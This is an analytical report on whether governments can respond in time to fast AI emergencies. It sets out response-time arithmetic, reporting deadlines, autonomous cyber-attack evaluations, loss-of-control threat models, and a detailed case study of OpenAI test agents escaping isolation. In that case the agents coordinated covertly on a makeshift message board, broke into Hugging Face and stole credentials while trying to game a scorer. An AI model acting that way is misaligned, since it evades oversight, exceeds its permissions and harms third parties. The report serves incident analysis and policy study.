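# Fast AI emergencies and the speed of diplomatic crisis response

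## Emergency time and response time: terms and existing deadlines

An AI emergency is an event in which an AI system causes, or is about to cause, serious harm that may cross borders, whether by accident, through misuse or because people have lost control of the system. Governments have long dealt with emergencies that cross borders by telling each other what has happened, discussing what it means and agreeing on what to do, which usually takes days or weeks. An AI system that trades on markets, runs part of a power grid or breaks into computers might do most of its damage in minutes or hours.

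Can a warning between governments matter if the harm happens before anyone sends it? The answer depends on two lengths of time. The harm window runs from the start of an emergency until most of its harm has happened or nobody can undo it any longer. The response time is the sum of the times that five steps take:

- Detect. Someone able to respond notices that something is happening. The delay from the start of the event to this moment is the detection latency.
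- Recognise. The responders work out what they are looking at. An AI emergency may at first look like an ordinary outage or an ordinary hack. Attribution, which means establishing which system, organisation or state an event came from, starts here and can drag on: OpenAI needed about a week to find that its own agents had probably carried out the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
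- Decide. Someone with the authority to do so chooses a response.
- Notify. Whoever knows about the event tells another state or body that it has happened.
- Act. Someone shuts the system down, disconnects the target or closes the hole.

A notification is a message that a government can send in a minute, without anyone's agreement and before it understands the event. It is easy to confuse with consultation, which means talks between states about what an event means and what to do about it. Consultation lasts as long as the parties have something to settle. Much of what people call slow diplomacy is consultation, and a government that insists on consulting before it notifies delays a message it could have sent much earlier.

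### When a warning arrives in time

A warning can prevent harm within the first window only if

detection + recognition + decision + notification + action < harm window.

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent escapes from a company in country A and damages hospital systems in country B for 72 hours. The company takes ten days to notice and another eight hours to work out what happened. A's government then takes 24 hours to decide to warn B, the message takes six hours to arrive, and B's hospitals take twelve hours to disconnect their systems. The total is 290 hours, or just over twelve days. If the two governments installed a hotline that cut transmission from six hours to one minute, the total would fall by about 2%, to 284 hours, and the hospitals would still disconnect about nine days after the damage had ended.

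The same hotline helps more if the company notices after one day instead of ten. It then cuts the response from 74 hours to 68, which is enough to meet the 72-hour window. The value of fast communication therefore depends on how fast the other steps are, and a government that can fund only one improvement should look first at its slowest step.

A response that arrives four hours early may still prevent little of the harm, though. If the harm builds up evenly over the 72 hours, stopping it at hour 68 avoids about 6% of it. If the harm doubles every six hours, as it might with something that copies itself, stopping it at the same point avoids about 37%, because much of the damage comes at the end. If the agent does nearly all its harm in the first hour, stopping it at hour 68 avoids almost nothing. The inequality is therefore a minimum requirement, and how much harm a timely response prevents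 depends on how the harm is spread over time as well as how long it lasts.

The sum also assumes that the five steps happen one after another, though they need not. A circuit breaker, a rule that halts activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a set limit, cuts the time for recognition and decision to almost nothing. Pre-delegated authority shortens only the decision step, by giving a lower official or an operator permission in advance to take a stated action under stated conditions. A standing protocol is a written procedure, agreed before any emergency, that fixes the triggers, contacts, messages and first actions so that nobody has to work them out during one. All three save time because the thinking is done beforehand, but they also raise the risk of acting on a false alarm (a warning of an event that is not happening), since there is less time to catch the mistake.

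Responding to an emergency takes longer when it crosses a border. The invented case understated country B's response time, because it allowed no time for B's government to ask whether the message was genuine, whether A was hiding something, and who in B had the power to order hospitals offline. In practice, the receiving state has to repeat the steps of recognising the emergency and deciding what to do, using evidence it did not collect. The quickest responses will tend to come from operators, because a company that can switch off its own system does not need a foreign government's help to do so.

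Proposals for AI crisis planning would shorten different steps of the response. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, recommends model shutdown protocols and circuit breakers, which speed up action. It also recommends that governments settle in advance who decides in a crisis and under what trigger conditions, which speeds up decision. Its proposed diplomatic back-channels, modelled on the Cold War "red phones", would help with notification and consultation. The paper also calls for companies to share more information with governments, on the ground that private firms control most of the data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. By the arithmetic above, this last proposal may matter most, since it is the one aimed at detection and recognition. Most of the paper, however, concerns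 the aftermath of a crisis. Its main argument is that a crisis could make states willing to accept binding rules that they now refuse, which does not depend on warnings arriving in time.

A late warning can still be worth sending, because an emergency may have more than one harm window. If hospitals in country C run the same software as those in country B but have not yet been harmed, a message that reaches B too late to help on day twelve could still spare C entirely. Retaliation between governments is another harm with its own window. If B does not know where the damage came from, it may blame a rival and retaliate. A could prevent this by stating plainly that the agent was its own, even days after the last computer failed.

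### Reporting deadlines in law

Several laws already set deadlines for reporting AI or cyber incidents. The European Union has the AI Act; a voluntary Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI models; and NIS2, a cybersecurity directive covering sectors such as energy, transport and health. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to companies that develop the most advanced models. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and the International Health Regulations, which bind members of the World Health Organization (WHO), provide a useful contrast from outside the field.

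| Instrument | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system to the national market surveillance authority, or in some cases the EU's AI Office | 15 days from awareness; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Applicable since 2 August 2026, but the rules on high-risk systems start only in December 2027 and August 2028 |
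| EU Code of Practice | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days, by severity | Voluntary; the legal duty behind it is in force |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer to the state Office of Emergency Services; to a suitable authority, such as the police, if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
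| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developer to the state | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU NIS2 directive | Company or public body in a covered sector to the national incident-response team or authority | Early warning in 24 hours; fuller notification in 72 hours; final report a month later | In force through national laws |
| Nuclear notification convention | State to the states that may suffer effects, and to the International Atomic Energy Agency | "Forthwith"; no number of hours | In force since 1986 |
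| International Health Regulations | State to the WHO | 24 hours after assessing the event | In force since 2007 |

Article 73 shows which of the five steps such a deadline covers. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within the limits in the table. Those limits run from the day the provider (or the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident, so they cover recognition, decision and notification but not detection. To report quickly, a provider may send an incomplete first report and complete it later. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. Nine days could therefore lawfully pass between the provider's first awareness of a disruption to critical infrastructure and an official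 measure, or 22 days for an incident in the ordinary category. The provider must also investigate and take corrective action without delay after reporting, so repairs need not wait for the authority.

It is hard to say whether Article 73 binds anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are products, or safety components of products, under EU safety law. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which was not postponed, so it keeps the general start date of 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* interprets the change as bringing the reporting duty forward for certain product-related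 systems.

But the duty falls only on providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amended Article 111 also applies the Act to high-risk systems already on the market before the Chapter III date only if their design changes significantly after that date, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate rule. Read literally, that exempts most of the systems on sale in late 2026. Article 73 therefore probably applies formally but covers very few systems until December 2027. The Commission's final guidance might have clarified this, but the Future of Privacy Forum reported in the summer of 2026 that it had still not appeared.

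The large general-purpose models most often discussed in connection with AI emergencies fall under a different article. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) notes that providers of models with systemic risk (the Act's category for the most capable and far-reaching models) report serious incidents to the AI Office under Article 55. They can meet their duties by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and others. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must submit a first report within two to 15 days, updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Code also addresses detection, which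 these deadlines do not cover, by requiring signatories to watch media reports, research papers and incident databases and to give users and outsiders a clear way to report problems.

Companies can decline to sign the Code and show compliance in another way. According to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission gained its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, including powers to demand information and order recalls. None of this makes the first report early enough to help in an emergency that lasts an hour, because the strictest deadline in the Code is two days, 48 times as long as the emergency.

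NIS2 sets a shorter deadline and puts the duty to report on the victim. A power company under attack must give an early warning within 24 hours, whether or not it knows that an AI system is behind the attack. If the attacking agent runs on a developer's model, the developer may have to report separately to the AI Office, under its own deadline, and officials in different offices then have to notice that the two reports describe one event. The Commission's draft guidance would reduce duplication where the high-risk system belongs to a sector with equivalent reporting rules. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, only violations of fundamental rights would then stay under Article 73, and all other incidents would follow the sector's rules. For critical infrastructure under NIS2, that would shorten the deadline for the first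 warning from two days to one. NIS2 itself may change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes proposed amendments as still under negotiation.

Most of these reports go from a company to a regulator. An American developer might have to report the same incident to the EU and to California on different deadlines, but none of the AI laws in the table requires the US government to tell any other government. Inside the EU, national authorities must pass Article 73 reports to the Commission immediately, and NIS2 requires them to inform other affected member states of a significant incident without undue delay. Outside the EU, the government that receives a company's report decides whether to warn other countries. The incident channel that the United States announced with China in September 2026 would let the two governments send each other such warnings.

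The nuclear convention and the health regulations instead start with a duty that one state owes to others or to an international body. The health regulations also limit the time for the recognition step. They expect national authorities to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, and the 24-hour limit for notification begins after that assessment. They also require each country to keep a contact point that the WHO can reach at any time. The AI Act has contact points too, but in the summer of 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum listed only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania as having notified theirs, while Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain were awaiting a final national decision.

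## How fast AI emergencies would unfold

AI emergencies fall roughly into three classes by how quickly they do harm. Automated systems that react to one another could do most of their damage in minutes. An autonomous cyber campaign would probably need hours or days. The theft of an advanced model, an AI system that has quietly escaped its developer's control and a biological weapon built with AI help would mostly do their harm over weeks or months. Researchers have measured parts of the cyber class, but their claims about the other two classes rest almost entirely on argument.

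Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the speed of a single action, the speed of the whole campaign and the speed of irreversible harm. An AI agent might copy a file in one second, spend three days moving through a hospital's network and do nothing irreversible until it publishes patients' records on the last evening. The hospital would have had three days to intervene, but anyone who timed only the file copy would conclude that intervention was impossible.

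### Minutes: automated systems reacting to one another

A "flash war" is a conflict that military systems escalate before their commanders can stop them. The best-known proponent of the idea is Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He took it from the stock market, where trading programs have set off sudden crashes by reacting to each other. In Foreign Policy (2018), he pointed out that battlefields have no equivalent of the stock market's circuit breakers.

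The argument is that a military gains speed by letting machines decide, so its rivals must speed up too or risk losing. Once both sides have automated, each system responds to the other's moves, and nobody has tested the two together because rivals do not share their software. People are too slow to interrupt the exchange. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Scharre gave the example of trading, where no human can intervene within milliseconds. Suppose two navies let their systems answer each other within two seconds, and a commander needs five minutes to understand what is going on. The systems could exchange 150 moves in that time. A stock exchange can halt all its traders at once, but nobody has the authority to stop both navies.

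Tshilidzi Marwala's *The Politics of Speed* (United Nations University, 2026) uses a thought experiment to show how such a loop might begin. One country's AI estimates a 70% chance of an attack, and the country's forces take up a defensive stance. The rival's AI classifies the stance as preparation for an attack and triggers a response, which raises the first AI's estimate further. Marwala offers no data for this scenario.

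AI seems to speed up some military work. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes a US Central Command video in which the speaker says AI tools turn processes that took hours or even days "into seconds". He was talking about sifting data, though, and an officer may still spend an hour deciding what to do with the result.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), political scientist Michael Horowitz set out both sides of the debate for nuclear-armed states and concluded that nobody has the evidence to settle it. He grants that leaders who fear a very quick defeat might loosen their control over weapons, but he thinks many warnings assume militaries will act against their own interests. Commanders want weapons that work and leaders want to decide for themselves when a conflict escalates, so both have reason not to hand control to software they cannot fully test.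 Faster detection could even give leaders more time to think. Some physical limits also remain. To destroy an enemy's mobile missile launchers, an attacker would have to track them all at once, send their positions to its weapons and wait for those weapons to arrive, by which time the launchers would have moved.

Flash war is therefore most plausible where carrying out a move takes no longer than deciding on it, as in cyber operations or electronic jamming. Ships and missiles take time to arrive, which gives people time to respond. A fast exchange could still start a slower one if, for instance, a cyber operation accidentally reached a command system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces. Scharre expects that, for political reasons, people will still have to suffer and die before wars end. If he is right, most of the deaths in a war that began in minutes would come later, while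 governments could still talk.

### Hours to days: autonomous cyber campaigns

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published the most useful measurements. It built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", which has around 20 machines according to The Decoder, a technology news site. A complete attack on the network takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

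The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten, compared with two of ten in The Decoder's earlier report. The newer Mythos Preview also succeeded in three of ten attempts at a second simulation, which involves industrial control systems and which no earlier model had completed.

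AISI did not report how long the models took. It reported progress in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, with a limit of 100 million per attempt. Converting tokens into hours requires knowing how fast the model ran and how much of the work it did in parallel. The 20 hours often cited with these results is an estimate of how long a human would take.

AISI did time one isolated task. According to Digital Today, a South Korean news site, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a reverse-engineering problem (working out how a program functions without its source code) that might take a human expert about 12 hours. If a model were also roughly 70 times as fast at the 20-hour network attack, it would finish in about 17 minutes. The real figure could be very different, because this was one successful run on an isolated problem, and a model attacking a network has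 to wait for other machines to respond. Still, a planner who assumed a harm window of 20 hours could be badly wrong.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both beat that trend. A doubling means that models can manage harder tasks on their own, not necessarily that an attack takes half as long.

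AISI's simulated networks were also easier to attack than many real ones. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and actions that would have set off an alarm carried no penalty. So far, then, the results are evidence only of what an agent can do when nobody responds. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders.

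Companies that investigate real break-ins publish a different measure, breakout time, which is the interval between an intruder's first access to a network and the intruder's move to a second machine. CrowdStrike (2026), an American cybersecurity company, reported that breakout time in criminal intrusions averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. It described the average as a 65% increase in speed from 2024, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes. The figures cover criminal intrusions in general, and CrowdStrike does not give a separate average for autonomous AI agents.

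Breakout time measures only how long an intruder takes to reach a second machine. The intruder may not have taken anything by then, and some thieves never need a second machine. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report*, published in August 2026, describes a criminal group that tricks employees over the phone into giving up access to their accounts. The group went from taking over an account to stealing data directly from online applications in under five minutes. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) reports another CrowdStrike case, in which data began leaving within four minutes of the first access. Because nobody can reliably recover stolen data, these two cases are better evidence of a short harm window than the 29-minute average breakout time.

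CrowdStrike sells products meant to stop fast intruders, so short breakout times are good for its business. Its data also come largely from its own customers. AISI has nothing to sell, but its job is to warn the government about AI risks, and it relies on AI companies for early access to their models.

Whole campaigns take much longer than the shortest company or government figures suggest. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* estimates that a complete offensive operation takes an expert weeks or months, and mentions a recent case in which a swarm of AI agents kept up an intrusion for several days. Irregular sells evaluations of AI models, so it gains if customers think long attacks need testing. Its estimate still fits the AISI results, because an agent may quickly finish attacking an undefended network, but a campaign against several defended organisations could easily take days.

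### Weeks to months: stolen models, covert loss of control and biological weapons

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the file that contains them and enough hardware can run the model. A thief might copy the file in hours, and the developer cannot then get every copy back. The harm comes later, once the thief has found computers to run the model on, removed its safeguards and put it to use. A warning sent after the theft can still help likely targets prepare.

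Biological weapons involve a similar gap between a fast digital step and slow harm. A model can answer a question in seconds, but the person who asked must still obtain materials, produce the agent and release it, and days may pass before anyone falls ill. Responding late can still do harm, even with this longer window. If an outbreak doubled every three days, a government that lost two weeks would face about 25 times as many cases.

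Loss of control is harder to classify by speed. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, define it as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* states that this "happens incrementally". A model might withhold information at first, later actively mislead people and eventually act against their intentions, while behaving normally most of the time. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, allow for a wider range, from an AI that rapidly copies itself out of its developer's computers to a gradual loss of human influence. Only covert loss of control clearly belongs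 in this category, since an AI that broke out openly would belong with the cyber campaigns.

A slow emergency can also become irreversible early. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US government's ability to respond, classes loss of control as a "time-sensitive" threat to national security. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. In the terms used here, the harm window closes when an incident passes from the first category to the second, which could happen months before most of the damage becomes visible.

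### Does machine speed make harm fast?

An AI agent speeds up only the part of a campaign that consists of its own work. Suppose an operation takes a human team 100 hours, with 60 hours at the keyboard and 40 hours waiting for employees to answer messages or for computers to become available. An agent that works 70 times as fast as a person cuts the keyboard work to under an hour, but the operation still takes about 41 hours, so it is only about 2.4 times as fast. People who expect short harm windows usually reason from the speed of a single action, and conclude that such an agent would finish the whole campaign 70 times sooner, before governments have understood what is happening.

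Whether that reply works depends on how much the waiting can shrink. The need for computing power slows an agent to some extent. AISI found that Mythos Preview got further when it could use more tokens, right up to the 100-million limit, so an escaped agent short of computing power would probably do worse. But it might steal what it needs. CrowdStrike has seen criminals hijack their victims' cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency and run language models. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments track computing resources, which could help expose an agent using a lot of them.

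Fooling people also takes time. The theft that took under five minutes began after an employee had given up the account, so CrowdStrike's figure leaves out the time the criminals spent finding and persuading that person. An AI could call hundreds of employees at once, which would shorten the wait for the first one to give in.

How defenders would respond is the largest unknown, because AISI's tests left them out. They often have little time to prepare. Of the attacks CrowdStrike saw in the first half of 2026 on software flaws with published demonstration code, 88% came within 48 hours of the code's publication. An organisation that installs updates once a week would often be too late.

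The better argument for short windows is that machines can attack many targets at once. CrowdStrike describes a criminal group that compromised more than 300 software components in one day, and other programs may depend on each of them. So far, though, faster attackers have not caused many more intrusions. CrowdStrike counted only about 4% more in the year to June 2026 than in the year before, even though it had widened its report to include automated attacks. The count is a poor measure of harm, however, because one intrusion can affect thousands of people.

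Physical production is the firmest limit on speed, because no amount of computing power can make a biological culture grow or a ship sail at machine speed. Machine speed is therefore the most reliable sign of a short harm window when the harm takes place entirely inside computers and doesn't depend on persuading anyone. The table applies this to each kind of emergency, though most of its entries are rough judgements.

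| Emergency | Single action | Whole event | When harm becomes irreversible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military systems reacting to each other | Milliseconds to seconds | Minutes for the first exchange, possibly months for the war | When weapons hit |
| Autonomous cyber campaign | Seconds to minutes | Hours to days | Within minutes for stolen data; later or never for systems with good backups |
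| Stolen model weights | Seconds to hours | Weeks to months | On copying for the theft; much later for attacks that use the model |
| Covert loss of control | Seconds | Weeks to months, perhaps less | When the AI has gained enough resources to resist containment |
| AI-assisted biological weapon | Seconds for the AI's advice | Weeks to months | Gradually, as people are exposed |

### Which emergencies leave room for a message

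In a flash war, governments have no time to communicate while the machines are fighting, but they can agree on rules beforehand. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which militaries would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy. Once the first clash has stopped, a government can also tell the other side that it was an accident and that no attack will follow.

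A foreign warning would do little for the first victim of a cyber campaign, because even the 24 hours that NIS2 allows for an early warning is about 50 times the average breakout time. Later victims could benefit if the campaign takes days. For example, an agent might break into a new organisation every eight hours for three days, nine in all. If a government sent a warning after 24 hours and the remaining organisations fixed the vulnerability six hours later, four organisations would be breached and five would be spared. The government would have time to notify others but hardly any to consult them. It also couldn't wait to find out who was responsible. In RAND's study of novice attackers, one AI model built on the progress of a different model, which would complicate attribution.

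Stolen weights and biological weapons leave time for notification and consultation. A company that discovers a theft could tell its government the same day, and the government could warn others long before the thief uses the model. After a biological release, neighbouring countries could start testing people and tracing contacts while still arguing about who did it. Covert loss of control may leave as much time, but only after someone notices it. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, so a developer with worrying evidence might spend weeks waiting for proof of harm while a warning would still help.

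## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computers. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The agents got past the isolation meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI took another twelve days to understand what they had done, and by then Hugging Face had been keeping them out for a week.

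Most of the dates and times below (all in UTC) come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on its own failure. OpenAI hired advisers, including CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but the independent researchers it invited had no mandate to examine how it had handled the incident.

### Warnings inside OpenAI, May to July

The agents got software packages from an internal server. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note on the server for other agents: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Others found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the board, along with some cases of unauthorized internet access. OpenAI does not state what the team did in response.

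On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, in which agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop. Of the five steps of a response, detection had worked and recognition had mostly worked, but the decision was wrong. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. A plausible explanation is that agents behaving like hackers during a hacking test looked like a sign that the test was working. Agents had also gained administrator rights on the server on 26 June, but responders discovered this only in July.

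The agents' traffic crashed the server late on 4 July. After a further alert on 5 July, responders this time found the administrator-level break-in, took the server offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running about five and a half hours after they opened a security incident. On 6 July OpenAI told the server's developer, JFrog, about the flaw the agents had used. So OpenAI could notify an outside company within a day when the problem looked like an ordinary software flaw, which security teams have procedures for.

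Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet realise that the message board existed or what the agents' communication meant. Responders at the company had identified the board eight days before the shutdown, but the people who could act on this information had not received it, so they repaired the server and restarted the agents.

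After the repair, agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July. The earliest runs that outside researchers later examined had begun around 21:00 the previous evening, so the new barriers may have held for only about three hours.

### The weekend of 11 July

By the evening of 8 July the agents had a new message board on the rebuilt server. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on it by 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

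Their explanation of the motive is that many of the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automated scorer worked. These agents had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. They had quickly worked out how to generate the answers anyway, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their records and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI was not using a scorer of that kind. A government trying to infer the motive from the stolen credentials and source code would have been very unlikely to guess this.

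At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, an agent first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face machine. At 16:07 an agent ran its own commands there. Less than 13 hours after first running code, the agents had administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of computers managed as one system). Hugging Face had a security team, unlike the AI Security Institute's simulated networks, but the agents seem to have got this far before anyone there reacted.

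*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, starting before the agents got inside. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). The agents did take production credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. They might have done far more damage with their access. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agents ran destructive commands to its cloud systems only as simulations. A slow response did Hugging Face less harm than it could have, for reasons unrelated to the responders.

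The attack also weakened greatly before anyone tried to stop it. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected external process killed them. OpenAI did not yet know about the intrusion. The remaining agents were still copying source code on 13 July, when Hugging Face locked them out.

Hugging Face probably detected the intrusion on Monday 13 July, about two days after the first data got out. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week" and describes the intruder moving through its systems over a weekend. The lockout also happened on the 13th. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend cover was part of the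 problem.

Hugging Face relied on AI to detect the intrusion. Its security systems record far more unusual events than its staff can read, so a language model separates likely threats from ordinary noise. Several of the signals it picked out, taken together, exposed the break-in. The company then ran AI agents over the log of the attack to rebuild the sequence of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the days people would have needed.

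A standing protocol could have prevented one delay. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models for the analysis, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. It now advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one.

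Hugging Face could not tell from any of this who had attacked it. Its disclosure mentions two possibilities, both wrong: a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or an unrestricted downloadable one.

### How the two companies found the connection

Hugging Face had informed law enforcement by the time it published its disclosure. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.) Neither company knew at the time that OpenAI was responsible for the attack.

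Two days later, at 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on its own systems. Agents from a different internal model had found material that the earlier agents had left behind and were using it to take over more of OpenAI's research network. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first shutdowns, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of at least one of the underlying machines.

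While cleaning up on 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved to an outside account. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face also reported that it had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its own investigation. This confirmed that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and OpenAI made that public on 21 July.

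The companies might have made the connection on 17 July if they had compared technical traces that day and Hugging Face had already found the server's name. OpenAI does not say whether Hugging Face had found it by then. The connection actually emerged from a routine request to cancel some credentials.

OpenAI took longer still to shut everything down. It had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that all work using the research model's family had stopped. On 25 July the company ended all training and use of the model that had done most of the damage. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family.

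### The intervals

| Interval | Start and end | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First observation at OpenAI to first data taken from Hugging Face | About 26 May to 11 July | About 46 days |
| Alert of 27 June to first data taken | 27 June to 11 July | 14 days |
| Internet access to the alert that led to a full response | 8 July, 00:06, to 19 July, 12:03 | 11 days and 12 hours |
| First code execution at Hugging Face to control of several clusters | 11 July, 16:07, to early 12 July | Under 13 hours |
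| First data taken to the last action that Hugging Face recovered | 11 July, 04:38, to 13 July, 14:14 | About 58 hours |
| End of the compromise to attribution | 13 July to 20 July | 7 days |
| Alert to first shutdowns at OpenAI | 19 July, 12:03 to 17:37 | About 5.5 hours |
| Attribution to shutdown of the last known checkpoint | 20 July to 29 July | 9 days |

If the 58 hours are treated as the harm window at Hugging Face, OpenAI acted well after it had closed. The company began stopping the agents about 205 hours after the start of the window, and 199 of those hours were detection latency. Recognition, decision and first action together took less than 3% of the total. With those steps unchanged, OpenAI would have had to notice the intrusion within about 52 hours to interrupt it before it ended.

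That sum does not include notification, because OpenAI could switch off its agents on its own and Hugging Face could lock them out without knowing whose they were.

### What a hotline could have carried

If the two companies had been in different countries, with a hotline between their governments, OpenAI's government would have had nothing to send before 20 July, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible.

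From 13 July, by contrast, the victim's government could have passed on a warning that autonomous agents of unknown origin were breaking in with credentials that users had accidentally exposed. Hugging Face published much the same information three days later, so this would have saved little time. But a private message can include details that a company would not put in a blog post. If Hugging Face had already found the name of OpenAI's server and sent it along, OpenAI might have recognised the server as its own days earlier, in time to prevent the second wave of attacks on its network. A warning can therefore be useful before anyone knows who is responsible, if it contains enough technical detail for the right recipient to recognise its systems.

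Neither version of the hotline would have used the best information available, which was what OpenAI's own staff saw in May and June. Nobody thought it worth escalating to the company's leaders, let alone to a government. A legal duty to report would probably not have changed this. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, who objects that reporting such incidents "is still voluntary". He presumably meant under federal law, since California's SB 53 already requires some reports. But SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery to report. If discovery means 20 July, OpenAI's public statement came two weeks before the deadline, and the law would have had no effect during the seven weeks when a report could have prevented something.

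### Would acting earlier have prevented it?

OpenAI accepts that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response, but says this is clear only in hindsight. It argues that AI agents can behave in new ways that fit neither a traditional security incident nor a traditional safety incident, so no single team recognises the problem as its own. The message board case partly supports this, since security staff saw a compromised server where a specialist in AI behaviour might have seen agents organising themselves.

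Critics think the warnings were plainer than that. In September 2026 Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, told Reuters that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the company's servers as early as 13 May. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, called this a "clear warning sign" in Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weakness 2 months before hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event, but the researchers believed the probing went further than its report described. They found no evidence that it led to a breach at the time.

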